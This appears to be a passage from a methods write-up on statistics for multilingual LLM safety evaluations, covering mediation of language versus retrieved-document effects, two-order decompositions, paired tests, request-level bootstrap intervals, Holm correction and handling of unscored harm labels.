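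Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through an intermediate variable. Here, the request language affects harm directly, through how the model handles the request, and indirectly, through the documents the search finds. In the terms of *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), the change from 20% to 31% is the natural direct effect and the change from 20% to 9% is the natural indirect effect.

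The direct effect is +11 and the indirect effect is −11, so they sum to zero, although the actual gap is −8. The two effects always add up to the total in linear systems, but they may not when the effect of language depends on the documents. Pearl shows that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from L back to English, which here gives 11 − 19 = −8. Evaluators can also report the interaction separately, here −8, as VanderWeele's four-way method does. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes that method.

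Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Pearl describes a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. To find the drug's natural direct effect, researchers would have to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without the drug. They usually can't observe that amount, because they would have to test the same patient both with and without the drug. According to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), random assignment alone doesn't identify natural effects, though it can give upper and lower bounds.

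Evaluators can test a language model twice without the first test affecting the second, so they can measure $H(L,en)$ directly by document replay, which pairs the request in $L$ with the English search results.

If the model wouldn't have searched for the English version, there are no English documents to replay. The evaluator can force a search, but then the results no longer describe the live system. Or the evaluator can record "no documents" for that request, which keeps the total closer to the live gap, but the part attributed to documents then includes the decision to search.

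#### Averaging the two orders

Averaging the results from the two orders gives +7 points for the model and −15 for the documents. This weights both orders equally and so splits the interaction equally between the two causes, though nothing about the system requires an equal split.

An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. If $H(en,L)$ were 15% instead of 9%, the L request would lead to 11 points more harm than the English request with the English documents, and 3 points less with the L documents. From the average of +4, a reader would conclude that the model is somewhat less safe in L, although this would be true only with the English documents.

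Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in real data in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* They used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which has the same two-order structure, to study why men and women in intensive care died at different rates. In one group of patients, the death rate was 3.5 points higher for men. Differences in the patients' measurements at admission added 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference group, but reduced it by 0.7 points when men were. The 0.7-point reduction wasn't statistically significant.

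Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets, though only two of the reversals were significant at the 5% level. TabPFN, a more flexible model, produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. They recommend always reporting both orders. For a language test, the easiest way to do this is to publish all four harm rates.

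### Paired tests and resampling by request

Each part of a gap is an estimate from a limited number of requests, so it needs a confidence interval. Some requests produce harmful answers far more often than others, whatever the language. Comparing each request with its translation removes much of this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions.

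Let $d_i$ be 1 if request $i$ gets a harmful answer only in language L, −1 if it gets one only in English, and 0 if the two labels match. The average $\bar d$ is the difference in harm rates, and its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

In the answer-language experiment by Nawal and colleagues, 183 of the 1,448 closed-weight pairs became harmful in the page's language and 80 became harmless, a net rise of 7.1 percentage points. The paired standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with about 1.8 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed to calculate how likely a split at least as uneven as 183 to 80 would be if both directions were equally common.

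Even 1.1 points is probably too small, because the 1,448 pairs come from no more than 296 requests. Each request can appear in up to 16 pairs, one for each combination of four models and four languages. The pairs aren't independent, because one unusual request could affect many of them. Running the same request several times doesn't fix this, because it adds no new requests.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole requests. The evaluator draws 296 requests at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the results for each one drawn, and recalculates the gap and its parts. This is repeated thousands of times (20,000 in the study's main comparisons), and the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, has a function that resamples whole groups this way. An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which gives each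 group its own random effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the model uses a single pooled variance for all groups, which is only an approximation if some groups vary more than others.

Nawal and colleagues calculated their main p-values with a sign-flip test. If language makes no difference, the English and L results for a request are interchangeable, so the test repeatedly flips the signs of the per-request differences at random. The p-value is the share of the resulting datasets whose average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

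Testing many languages also makes a false alarm more likely. Holm's correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the final report.

These choices can change a conclusion. For the small open models in Swahili, harm on matched cases fell by 6.7 points. McNemar's test, which treated every case as independent, gave p = 0.010. The test that grouped cases by request gave p = 0.102 after Holm's correction for six languages, which implies about 0.034 before correction. The fall may be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the first p-value suggests.

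The interaction between model and documents is harder to measure than either effect because it is a difference between two differences. In the English-Swahili plan, the margin of error for one difference was about 5 points with 300 requests. If the errors in the two differences are independent, the margin for the interaction is about 7 points with the same requests, so an interaction of −8 points would be barely distinguishable from zero.

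### Missing scores

An interval calculated only from scored answers doesn't include the uncertainty from missing ones. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 208 of the 296 English requests, but only 60 of those calls have a usable harm label. In Igbo, it made 294 calls, and 79 have a usable label. The estimated yield depends heavily on how the other calls are counted.

| Treatment of unscored calls | Yield, English | Yield, Igbo | Change |
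|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assume the same harm rate as scored calls | 44.5% | 70.4% | +25.9 |
| Leave those requests out | 25.7% | 69.1% | +43.5 |
| Count them as harmless | 12.8% | 18.9% | +6.1 |
| Count them as harmful | 62.8% | 91.6% | +28.7 |

The error could be larger than in any of these rows, because the missing answers could be mostly harmful in one language and mostly harmless in the other. With no assumptions about the missing answers, the change could be anywhere from −44 to +79 points.

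Nawal and colleagues exclude unscored tool calls from their yield figures but keep requests where the model made no call. This lowers the apparent admission rate of a model with many unscored calls. For example, Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70% of the English requests, but for only 41% of the English requests counted in its yield.

The effect is large enough to change the result for the small open models. Their average published yield rises from 32.3% in English to 46.7% in Igbo, an increase of 14.4 percentage points. Among cases with a usable outcome in both languages, the increase is 3.4 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 8.7. Part of the difference between the two increases may come from weighting, because the second comparison gives less weight to models with many missing scores.

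Evaluators can reasonably assume that unscored calls resemble scored ones if the labels are missing at random, for example because the judge's service failed. The assumption is risky if the model returned no text, since models may do that more often for some requests or languages than others. Evaluators can rerun failed calls, have people label the answers that the judge couldn't score, and report how many calls remain unscored in each language.
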